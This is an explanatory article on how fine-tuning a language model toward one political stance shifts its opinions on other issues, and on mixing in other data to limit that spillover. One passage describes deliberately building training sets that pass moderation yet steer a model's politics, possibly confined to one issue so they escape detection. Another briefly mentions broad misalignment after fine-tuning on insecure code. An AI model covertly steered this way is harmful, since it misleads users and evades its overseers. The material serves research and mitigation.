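# Mixing opposite-stance, neutral and general data into political fine-tuning to limit spillover

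## Fine-tuning on one political issue and the drift of other opinions

Supervised fine-tuning is a standard way to change how a language model behaves. A developer takes a model that already answers questions and trains it further on a modest set of example answers to make it answer like them. This can also give the model a political opinion. Training a model on several hundred answers that argue against gun control will generally make it argue the same way, and will often also shift its answers on subjects the examples never mentioned, such as taxation, race or immigration.

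The target issue is the one on which the developer trains the model to take a stance, and the target shift is how far the model's answers on that issue move. Spillover is change in its answers on issues that the stance examples don't cover. To get a target shift without spillover, a developer can try mixing, which means adding other kinds of examples to the training set. Few experiments have tested mixing directly on political opinions.

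### What the training does

Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. In one example from *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), the prompt asks whether buying any firearm should require a licence, much as driving does. The left-leaning answer endorses the licence as a sensible safety measure. The right-leaning answer rejects it, appeals to the Second Amendment and calls for better enforcement of existing law. A developer who wants a model to oppose gun control puts the prompt and the right-leaning answer in the training file, along with hundreds of similar pairs.

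A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training measures how well those probabilities fit the desired answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss is small when the model already finds each token of the desired answer likely. After every small batch of examples, an algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the whole file is an epoch, and the two main experiments below ran for between two and eight.

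Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A variant that uses fewer computing resources freezes them and trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapter adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$, up to a fixed scale factor on $BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about 524,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

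The loss is summed only over the answers in the training file. If those answers are all about guns, the loss has no term for what the model says about immigration. But the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change that lowers the loss on guns can also change the model's answers on immigration without penalty. The formula shows only that other opinions can move, so experiments are needed to measure how far they do.

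### Six topics and two leanings

Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this drift. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate roughly a thousand new questions on each of six topics from Pew Research Center surveys: crime and guns, economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They modeled the new questions on the survey questions and discarded any whose wording overlapped heavily with earlier ones. GPT-4 then answered each question twice, once from a left-leaning perspective and once from a right-leaning one, in under 100 words and without naming the leaning. The dataset, IdeoINST, has about 6,000 questions and 12,000 answers.

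The team fine-tuned two models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on about 1,000 answers that all leaned the same way politically on one topic, then questioned them on all six topics. Before training, they used another model to filter out questions that touched any of the other five topics, so overlap between topics should explain little of the result. GPT-4 labelled every response left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the score is the average of these labels.

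The table gives the scores for Llama-2-7B with gender and sexuality as the target issue. They were calculated by subtraction from the label fractions that Chen and colleagues report.

| Topic | Before training | After left-leaning gender answers | After right-leaning gender answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality (target) | −0.78 | −0.96 | +0.34 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.94 | +0.59 |
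| Race | −0.83 | −0.95 | +0.33 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.82 | +0.22 |
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.68 | +0.18 |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.53 | +0.09 |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about gender moved the economy score by 1.25 points and the gender score by 1.12. The training answers may partly explain why the economy score moved more, since GPT-4 judged only 43% of the supposedly right-leaning gender answers to be right-leaning and 49% to be neutral. In the leftward run, the gender score had little room to move because it started near the end of the scale, while the immigration score started in the middle and moved 0.80. GPT-3.5's scores moved more overall than Llama-2-7B's. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race moved its science score from −0.52 to about +0.35.

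In one exception to this pattern, fine-tuning on right-leaning immigration answers moved Llama-2-7B slightly left on guns, from −0.06 to −0.25. Only 100 left-leaning gender answers moved the immigration score to about −0.7, though 100 right-leaning ones barely changed it. Mixing 1,000 gender answers with about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples did not eliminate the spillover.

I would not lean too hard on the exact sizes.

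Chen and colleagues' published template for eliciting responses tells the model to take a distinct political position, so the scores measure which side a model picks when told to pick one. GPT-4 also wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have recognised its own partisan phrasing. However, three human annotators agreed well with GPT-4's labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was between 0.70 and 0.73). The team also gave the fine-tuned models the 62 human-written questions of the Political Compass test, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. All 24 combinations of model, topic and leaning moved in the trained direction, by between 0.03 and 0.89.

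Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, start from this result, which they credit to Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned four newer models on IdeoINST, aiming to change one stance without affecting unrelated ones. To limit spillover, they freeze parts of the network and leave the training data unchanged. Fine-tuning on non-political examples can also shift political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to support coastal teams and another to support southern ones, and some of their answers to nine political questions moved away from the original model's.

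### Two hundred answers about economics

The IdeoINST answers convey their leaning subtly, without political labels, but the questions were written to draw out political opinions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether drier material has the same effect in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 economics questions and produced a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, all in academic prose. For a question about what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer supports taxing consumption rather than capital and profits, the left-leaning one supports progressive taxation of capital and wealth, and the balanced one discusses the trade-off between efficiency and equity. They used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other subjects.

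The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set for four epochs, one example at a time, for a total of 800 updates. They then asked the model questions from ten categories outside economics, including criminal justice, health, pre-1900 history and cultural taste. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). This scale is half as long as Chen and colleagues' scale and runs in the opposite direction, so a negative shift here means a move to the right.

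All ten categories moved right after right-leaning training, from −0.13 on cultural taste to −0.32 on criminal justice, and left after left-leaning training, by between +0.15 and +0.23. The mean shifts, calculated from the category figures, were −0.20 and +0.19. On 25 questions about economics, the target issue, that were kept out of the training set, the shifts were −0.23 and +0.26. The average spillover was therefore about 88% of the target shift after right-leaning training and 75% after left-leaning training. Answers to questions about hobbies and games hardly moved, and scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the shifts.

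The confidence intervals exclude zero in all twenty cases, but they describe variation between prompts. Graham and colleagues list only one trained model per dataset, so we don't know how much a second training run would differ. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. When they replaced the judge with 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the model picked the left-coded one 23% of the time after right-leaning training and 84% after left-leaning training.

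The spillover included extreme answers to open questions, such as what the model thought about immigrants or Jewish people. A judge rated 28% of the right-leaning economics model's sampled answers as extreme, and none of the original model's.

Tone and model both changed the size of the effect. Rewriting the answers in the friendlier style of a chat assistant reduced the mean shifts to about −0.13 (rightward) and +0.16 (leftward). On Google's open model Gemma-3 12B, which the team trained with rank-64 adapters for eight epochs, they fell to −0.04 and +0.09. The rightward Gemma figure is weak evidence of an ideological shift, because the balanced economics answers moved the same model further right (−0.06). The forced-choice test showed a clearer difference, with shifts of −0.18 for the right-leaning answers and −0.07 for the balanced ones.

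Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. They took GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning and added five of the right-leaning training examples to its instructions, along with a request to keep the same values on every topic. Its economics answers moved by −0.21, nearly as far as after fine-tuning, but the mean shift across the other ten categories was only about −0.01. GPT-4.1 can therefore display a stance confined to economics. Five left-leaning examples did not produce the same separation, moving economics by +0.17 and the other categories by about +0.15.

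### Who wants a confined stance, and who fears a loose one

Graham and colleagues point out that companies and other practitioners often adapt models to particular beliefs, values or expertise. As a hypothetical example, a tenants' union might want a chatbot that argues for rent control but otherwise behaves like the original model. Spillover would give the chatbot opinions on policing and medicine that nobody at the union chose.

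Other developers want a model with no political stance but may give it one by accident. In the same study, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant, with an emphasis on diversity and inclusion, moved its opinions on the ten other categories left by 0.15. Slanted practical answers about business and finance produced a shift roughly three quarters as large as the academic economics sets did.

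Such training could also be misused deliberately. Kristina Lerman, a co-author of the 2024 study, told Blumenthal (2024), in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, that parties or activists might use it to spread their beliefs or influence elections, and that companies might use it to favour their products or undermine regulation. Graham and colleagues add that an attacker could build a training set that passes moderation and still steers the model. Confining the stance to one issue does not prevent such misuse and might make it harder to detect, because a broad political questionnaire could miss it. The point about detection is an inference that neither team tested.

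### What a developer can mix in

Adding examples to the fine-tuning data adds terms to the loss. If a dataset about guns also includes answers about immigration, a weight change that improves the gun answers but worsens the immigration answers will raise the loss on the latter. What the added examples protect depends on their content, which can be of four kinds. Opposite-stance data contains answers from the political side opposite the trained stance, on the target issue or on other issues. Balanced data contains political answers that favour neither side, though these may still differ from the model's earlier position. Baseline answers are the model's own answers from before fine-tuning, added to the training set to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. General instruction data contains ordinary assistant examples with no political content, such as coding or how-to questions.

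Both political studies tried mixing in general data, and some spillover remained in both. Graham and colleagues used one general example for each economics example. In their conference summary, they leave other mitigations to future work.

Researchers have more experience with mixing data in two related areas, catastrophic forgetting and emergent misalignment. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when a model trains on something new. A common countermeasure is replay, training on old or general data alongside the new. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code. Neither area concerns political opinions, so results from them apply to political spillover only by analogy.

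## Telling a confined stance from a diluted one

If a developer adds other examples to the gun answers and the model's opinion on immigration then shifts less, the mixture may have confined the trained stance to guns or only weakened it. Training for half as long might also reduce the shift on immigration. The model's score on guns distinguishes the two cases, so a test of mixing needs at least three models: the original, one trained only on the stance answers, and one trained on the mixture.

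### Retention

Let $s_i(m)$ be model $m$'s average score on issue $i$, on any scale that runs from left to right. Write $m_0$ for the original model, $m_1$ for the one trained on the stance answers alone and $m_2$ for the mixed one. If $t$ is the target issue and $U$ is a list of $n$ issues absent from the stance data, the target shift and the spillover are

$$T(m) = s_t(m) - s_t(m_0), \qquad S(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in U}\left|s_i(m) - s_i(m_0)\right|$$

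Retention is the part of each that survives mixing:

$$R_T = \frac{T(m_2)}{T(m_1)}, \qquad R_S = \frac{S(m_2)}{S(m_1)}$$

Mixing is selective when $R_S$ is smaller than $R_T$. When the two are about equal, the mixture has only diluted the training. When $R_S$ is larger, the added data has weakened the stance more than it has reduced the spillover.

Here is an invented example with two mixtures that have the same spillover.

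| Training data | Target shift | Spillover | Target retention | Spillover retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance answers only | 0.80 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Mixture A | 0.76 | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Mixture B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 50% |

Spillover alone doesn't distinguish A from B, but A keeps nearly all of the trained opinion, while B loses half of it along with half of the spillover. Graham and colleagues report the spillover of their mixed economics models but not those models' scores on economics, so their results can't show whether the stance was confined or diluted.

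Comparing fractions assumes that stance and spillover grow in proportion during training, which they may not. A stricter test compares mixture B with a stance-only model stopped early, when its target shift is also 0.40. If that model's spillover were 0.10, mixture B would be worse than training less.

Retention is also noisy because it is a ratio of two estimates. In the economics experiment, for example, the rightward target shift has a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.15. Two measurements this imprecise could not reliably distinguish 95% retention from 70%, unless their errors largely cancelled because both models answered the same questions.

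### Which opinions count as unrelated

The definition of spillover covers movement on every issue absent from the stance data, and some of that movement may be reasonable. When one opinion gives a reason for another, a developer might welcome the movement as consistency. But two opinions may also go together only because people in the same party or social circle tend to hold both. If the model moves for that reason, it has acquired an opinion that nothing in the training data argues for.

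The Political Compass test includes the statements that the rich pay too much tax and that charity helps the disadvantaged better than social security does. Lower taxes leave less money for social security, so there is some reason for a model trained to agree with the first statement to move towards the second. I would leave pairs like this out of the spillover average and report them separately.

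Economics and immigration are harder to classify. When asked about immigrants, Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics model answered that low-skilled immigration lowers native wages and costs the state more than it brings in. The model may be applying economic reasoning to a new subject, but a belief in free markets also supports letting employers hire across borders, so the trained view doesn't determine the answer. The same team trained another model on 150 answers about music written by a classical-music snob, and that model's published answer on immigrants contains the same fiscal claim word for word. These examples were picked for being extreme, but they show that an economic argument in an answer need not come from economic training.

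Economics and guns have no such link. Whether capital gains deserve a lower tax rate has no bearing on whether a gun buyer needs a licence, though in the United States opinions on the two tend to follow party lines. Graham and colleagues tested this pair with OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled from Pew surveys of Americans. They scored how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. On the 2020 gun questions, the score was +0.21 after left-leaning economics training and −0.03 after right-leaning training. On trust in science, it was about zero after either kind of training. The movement on guns is a side effect unless the goal is to match a typical partisan.

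Even that standard fails for the study's oddest result. When asked to choose between physical left and right, for example at a fork in the road, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-leaning economics model 49% and the left-leaning one 36%.

Since almost any two opinions can be connected after the fact, developers should sort the issues before training. They could group them by whether they are linked by argument, only by party, or by neither, then report retention for each group. The right list also depends on how the model will be used. For example, the tenants' union with the rent-control chatbot might be glad if its stance on property tax also shifted.

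### How a score can mislead

The formula for spillover uses absolute values because signed shifts can cancel. The classical-music model moved right by 0.19 on personal relationships and left by 0.10 on non-Western politics and 0.08 on the environment. Its signed average over ten categories is −0.03, but the average size of the shifts is about 0.07. Absolute values also count random variation as movement, so the average never quite reaches zero. Scoring the original model twice gives an estimate of how large the average would be from random variation alone. Opposite shifts on separate questions within one issue can still cancel, because they are combined into a single score before the absolute value is taken.

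The answers also have to be scored, often by another language model with its own political lean. In the economics experiment, GPT-4.1 judged fine-tuned versions of itself. A steady lean does limited harm. If the judge gives a score of $a + b\,s$ when the true score is $s$, then $a$ cancels out of every shift and $b$ cancels out of every retention.

A judge's score can still reflect something other than opinion, such as tone. Giving the right-leaning economics answers a chat assistant's tone cut the judged shift by about a third. The tone made little difference on forced choices, which need no judge. The model picked the left-coded option 27% of the time with the assistant's tone and 23% without it. The open answers may really have been milder, or the judge may have mistaken dry prose for conservatism. General instruction data usually has an assistant's tone too, so mixing it in could lower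 a judged spillover score without changing which side the model picks.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) criticize the use of forced choice in the Political Compass test, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pushed models to pick one of the four. When the team instead asked two models to write freely but take a clear stance, GPT-3.5 reversed its answer on 19 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Small changes in wording also mattered. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than say how it "perceives" a statement, moved its economic score from −1.5 to −3.2 on a scale from −10 to +10.

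*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent basis for comparing millions of responses, but concedes that it misses what a model would say in open conversation. The defence is fair for before-and-after comparisons if the test's distortion stays fixed and so cancels out, but it may not stay fixed. In Gemma-3 12B, judged open answers moved further after left-leaning economics training than after right-leaning training, while forced choices showed the reverse (+0.07 against −0.18).

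OpinionQA avoids both the judge and the need to make a model reply in the right format. Graham and colleagues read the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters and compare them with the answers of a group $G$ of survey respondents:

$$\mathrm{Rep}_G = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\widetilde{W}_1\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $D_M$ and $D_G$ are the model's and the group's distributions over the ordered options, and $\widetilde{W}_1$ measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The main figure subtracts the Republican value from the Democratic one, and it fell from +0.047 to +0.008 after right-leaning economics training. It fell because similarity to Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while similarity to Democrats barely changed (0.709 before, 0.710 after). The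 model became more like the public as a whole, so it may partly have become less sure of its answers. The questions also cover economic inequality, so the overall figure mixes spillover with change on the target issue. Röttger and colleagues also criticise the multiple-choice format, in which they include OpinionQA, because real users seldom ask survey questions.

A confined stance is also harder to tell from a diluted one when the original model won't give an opinion. Röttger and colleagues offered ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one. Zephyr and three versions of GPT never gave a valid answer, and Llama-2-7B gave one for 6.5% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models stressed in 95 that they could not hold opinions and argued both sides in 63. They refused to give any answer in only six.

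Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 immigration questions and the scorer counts each refusal as neutral. If fine-tuning on guns makes the model answer all 100, its immigration score may jump even though it leans the same way it would have if pressed before. Dropping the declined questions doesn't fix this, because the before and after scores then cover different questions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B's starting scores near zero on immigration, guns and science could reflect balanced answers, non-answers, or left and right answers that cancel. Adding assistant data might also make a model decline more questions again, which would lower the spillover score even if the lean had not changed. A study of mixing should therefore report how often each model takes a side, separately from which side it takes.

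### Why neutral data needs its own run

Training on almost anything may move a model's political scores, but retention is calculated by comparing two trained models with the original, as if every change came from the stance answers or the mixing. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 on eight datasets. Four were political, including news articles and conversations with American voters. The other four were neutral counterparts, consisting of film reviews, general assistant conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The team ran the Political Compass test on the models with about ten phrasings and eight generation settings, and collected 2,693 completed tests.

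They conclude that political and neutral datasets do not lead to different shifts. Their detailed results cover 15 model-task pairings, with two scores for each. Neutral data changed the score significantly in 25 of these 30 cases, and political data did so in 21. Some neutral shifts were large. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points on the 20-point scale, compared with 2.36 for summaries of political news.

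The conclusion applies only to how often scores move, because the neutral and political models' final scores differed significantly in 25 of the 30 direct comparisons. The political datasets also weren't written to argue for one side, so the study doesn't show that mathematics problems shift scores as much as partisan answers do. We also don't know how much a repeat run would change the political scores, because the team trained on one dataset with three random seeds but compared only the quality of the resulting summaries. The study does show that a political score can move a good deal without any political content in the training data.

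For mixing, the main worry is the direction of that movement. After training on general assistant conversations, the kind of data a developer might add, Llama changed about half of its answers, and 72% of the changes went right. After training on the political conversations, 74% went left. Suppose stance answers alone would move immigration by +0.30 and the added data alone would move it by −0.20. If the two effects add, the mixed model would show +0.10, a spillover retention of 33%. The added data would appear to protect against spillover only because it pushed the other way, and it would make the spillover worse for a stance from the opposite side. The direction can also differ between models, since both kinds of conversation moved most of Falcon's changed answers left.

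To address this, the developer can train a fourth model on the added data alone, for as many updates as that data receives in the mixture. If this model's opinions on the other issues stay close to the original model's, the added examples probably kept those opinions from shifting in the mixture. If its opinions change, the developer has to check whether two opposite shifts are cancelling out in the model trained on the mixture.

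Training on a neutral version of the stance data helps estimate how much of the original spillover came from the stance. On OpinionQA, training on balanced economics answers lowered the Democratic-minus-Republican score by 0.013, a third of the 0.039 drop after training on right-leaning answers. The difference between these drops is only a rough estimate of the stance's effect, because the balanced answers may also lean politically and the effects of two datasets may not be additive.

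## Why other opinions move, and what each explanation predicts

Added examples can keep other opinions from changing only if they act on whatever causes the change. There are four candidate explanations. Stance training may change a part of the network that affects answers on many political issues. It may lead the model to answer as a certain kind of person would. It may weaken restraint that the model learned in earlier training. Or it may only make the model more willing to state opinions. More than one of these could be true. The evidence for them comes mostly from political experiments, but the predictions about added data rest only on reasoning.

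### A shared political component

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network made up of thousands of units called neurons. For every token, a neuron produces a number, its activation, which influences the layers above. Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations depend on political leaning. For each of the six IdeoINST topics, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers and another on right-leaning ones. They ran both copies over the same text and gave each neuron $i$ the score

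$$d_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{R}(j)-a_i^{L}(j)\right)^2}$$

where $a_i^{R}(j)$ and $a_i^{L}(j)$ are its activations in the right- and left-leaning copies at answer token $j$, and $N$ is the number of answer tokens. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores form the list for that topic. Neurons on all six lists are "general political neurons", and the rest of each list is "topic-specific".

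General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. These shares add up to 5% because the team chose that cutoff, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, since about 87% of each topic's list appears on all six, whereas six unrelated lists would share almost nothing. However, the score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies in general, so some of the shared neurons may respond strongly to any fine-tuning. Comparing copies trained on formal and casual answers would help estimate how many. The term "topic-specific" is also loose, since it includes neurons on five of the six lists.

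Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to check whether these neurons affect what the model writes. They recorded a group of neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy and inserted them into the original model as it answered, leaving everything else unchanged. The original Llama-3.1-8B leaned left on all six topics. Patching the general neurons shifted its answers to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons specific to one topic clearly shifted its answers on that topic, but only slightly on the others. They report the same pattern in three other models.

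Their remedy, InhibitFT, fine-tunes the model on right-leaning answers while freezing only the general neurons' output weights and biases. The table gives the resulting error for Llama-3.1-8B, measured as the root mean square shift on the five topics absent from training, on a scale from −1 to +1. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen | Fall with general neurons frozen |
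|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy and inequality | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6% for this model. The mean fall is 0.207 points, but the mean percentage fall is 31%, so the reported figure seems to be the fall in points written as a percentage. The same goes for their figures for both Qwen models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reported 20.3% matches neither the fall in points (0.152) nor the percentage fall (38%). The abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still gives "20% on average". Going by the error tables, the method removes roughly a third of the spillover, which is more than the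 abstract reports.

Freezing random neurons raised the error in every row, so the benefit doesn't come just from training fewer weights. The team describe the target shift as unaffected, but they show it only in charts, without the numbers needed to calculate how much of it was retained. They also tested only rightward training, mostly on models that started on the left.

One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Raising the cutoff adds neurons to the frozen group without removing any, so it should block the shared component at least as well. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the mean error rose from 0.42 at a 5% cutoff to 0.58 at 25%, not far below the 0.63 of ordinary fine-tuning. The team attributes this to a loose cutoff no longer separating general from topic-specific neurons. Blocking too many neurons might also force training to reach the target through other weights, which then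 affect other topics.

Other work suggests that such weights exist. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting models' ideological leaning in several languages by adjusting attention heads, a part of each layer that InhibitFT leaves free to change. Studies differ on where in the network the political signal sits. Zhang and colleagues first placed most of the neurons they identified in the topmost layers, but the ACL abstract now lists the middle and later layers. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) finds the strongest signal in the middle layers. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) finds that, within globalisation and within the economy, left, centre and right texts fall roughly in order along one direction in the activations of two models, but this doesn't establish that the two areas share a direction.

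A toy calculation shows what a shared component would mean for mixing. Suppose training moves the model's opinion on issue $i$ by $g + h_i$, where $g$ is the same for every issue and $h_i$ affects only issue $i$. The stance data requires $g + h_t = 1$ on the target issue $t$. If training makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by the sum of squares, then $g = h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and every other issue moves half as far as the target. Now add baseline answers on $k$ other issues, each requiring $g + h_i = 0$. The smallest change becomes

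$$g = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

With three protected issues, $g$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the target still moves the full distance. This also reduces movement on issues outside the mixture, because all issues share $g$. Opposite-stance answers have a stronger effect. If one other issue has to move by −1, $g$ falls to zero and the remaining issues stay still, but the model acquires an unwanted opinion on that one issue. With two such issues, $g$ becomes −0.25 and the remaining issues move in the opposite direction from the target. Balanced answers would act like baseline answers only if the model was balanced to begin with. General instruction data would do little, since a coding answer doesn't constrain $g$ or $h_i$.

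Real training doesn't have to split the change evenly. In the economics experiment, the average spillover was 75% to 88% of the target shift. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that general solutions are easier to learn than narrow ones. If that holds here, $g$ would receive more than half of the change.

### An inferred persona

Someone who reads two hundred dry defences of free markets could probably guess how their writer votes. A model trained on those texts may similarly pick up the writer's politics and answer questions about prisons or schools as that writer would. Graham and colleagues think a persona of this kind partly explains their results.

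The comparison between fine-tuning and a prompt containing five training examples helps test the idea. If recognising the writer is enough to cause spillover, the prompt should cause it too. The table shows the shifts on some of the topics, where negative numbers mean movement to the right. The means in the last row were calculated from the category figures.

| Topic | Right-leaning, fine-tuned | Right-leaning, prompted | Left-leaning, fine-tuned | Left-leaning, prompted |
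|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics (target) | −0.23 | −0.22 | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Mean of ten other topics | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

On economics, prompting moved the model nearly as far as fine-tuning in both directions, though the leftward shift depended on the examples used and averaged +0.17 over five random draws. On the other topics, the left-leaning prompt reproduced about 78% of the shift from fine-tuning and the right-leaning prompt about 5%. Results were similar when the examples were presented as earlier turns of the conversation or when the answers were written by the fine-tuned model. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting indicates the direction of the spillover and that fine-tuning moves the model further in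 that direction. This conclusion doesn't hold for criminal justice, where the right-leaning prompt moved the model left.

The leftward match is weaker evidence for a persona than it looks. Placing five of the classical-music snob's answers in the prompt also moved opinions on criminal justice left by 0.19 and on the environment left by 0.17, though fine-tuning on that dataset barely changed opinions on criminal justice. An opinionated voice of any kind may bring out a left lean that GPT-4.1 already has. This would also explain why right-leaning economics examples moved opinions on criminal justice left. Zhang (2025) studied political representations inside models in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* and found that interventions affect liberal and conservative outputs unequally. Zhang suggested biased pretraining data and later alignment training as possible causes.

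The persona explanation gets stronger support from training data that contains no political argument. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country to hip-hop. The model's opinions on the ten topics moved right by 0.22 on average, about as far as after right-leaning economics training. Answers in the voice of a progressive fan of pop and hip-hop moved them left by 0.15. A model trained on pseudoscientific food advice endorsed claims framed as challenges to the mainstream, whether they were left- or right-coded. That looks more like adopting a contrarian character than moving along a left-right scale.

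Describing a persona in the prompt also changes political answers, in ways that depend on the description. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, personas with a historical theme tended to fall to the left of a model's usual position, while overtly political ones spread towards opposite corners of the Political Compass. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer as a market-minded economist, its economics answers moved right by 0.35, further than after fine-tuning. But on other subjects, they found more of an academic tone than a coherent ideology. They leave it to future work to test whether a single internal identity causes the spillover.

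A persona might work through the shared neurons, so both explanations can be true. They differ on which added data should help. If spillover comes from a persona, added answers should help when they make the obvious persona implausible. Answers that favour higher taxes, mixed with answers against gun control, don't fit a standard American conservative. But some combinations only suggest a different persona. Opposition to gun control and support for open borders fit a libertarian, and a model trained on both might also start to favour legalising drugs. Balanced political answers should work if they make the writer look like an even-handed assistant with one firm opinion. General instruction data could help for the same reason, as long as the model doesn't learn one persona for coding questions and another for politics.

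### Forgotten restraint

Developers train chat models to avoid extreme statements and often to decline to take political sides. Fine-tuning on a few hundred essays, without examples of that behaviour, may weaken it. The model's political opinions could then shift even if the essays were politically neutral.

Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly right on all ten other topics, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues think that balanced economics still carries right-coded implications for a model that starts on the left. Forgetting could also explain the shift, and two results are consistent with it. Five balanced examples in the prompt left the model's economics score almost unchanged (+0.01), while fine-tuning on balanced answers moved it by −0.04. Rewriting the balanced answers in a chat assistant's tone cut the average drift on the other topics by about 70%.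 All of these shifts are small.

Forgetting alone can't explain the main result. Forgetting should shift a model the same way whichever stance the data takes, but fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right- and left-leaning economics answers shifted it by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. The average of the two shifts, which estimates any effect they share, is close to zero.

Forgetting may instead remove a barrier that limits how far a stance spreads. Graham and colleagues used 85 prompts designed to elicit extreme right-wing content, some of them forceful. The original model scored 0.09 for extremity on a scale from 0 to 1, while the right-leaning economics model and the balanced model both scored 0.28. In a rerun with more samples, the balanced model's score rose a little over half as much as the right-leaning model's. But the balanced model gave no extreme answers to open questions, such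 as what it thought about immigrants, while 28% of the right-leaning model's answers were extreme. The balanced training apparently weakened the model's resistance to pressure without leading it to volunteer extreme views.

The same barrier could explain why the right-leaning examples in the prompt caused so little spillover. GPT-4.1's assistant training was still intact in that test, and the team observed that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning was largest for outputs that safety training would normally suppress. They also tested prompting outside politics, giving GPT-4.1 examples of insecure code. Prompting again failed to reproduce the broad change that fine-tuning caused. The prompted model's answers to eight general questions averaged 94 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 88 for a model fine-tuned on such code.

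If other opinions move because the model forgets its earlier behaviour, then replaying examples of that behaviour during fine-tuning should limit the movement. Baseline answers should work best because they contain the behaviour that the model would otherwise lose. General instruction data should also help to the extent that it resembles the original assistant training, even if it never mentions politics. Partisan answers from the opposite side should help little and could cause more forgetting, because they are as far from the model's earlier behaviour as the stance data is.

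### A readiness to state opinions

Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* suggests that opinionated data might teach a model something simpler, which is to have opinions at all. The study fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions about its favourite sports team, each answered with a team's name. One dataset had 99 examples with teams from the American South, and the other had 98 with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the model trained on southern teams to become more conservative and the one trained on coastal teams to become more liberal.

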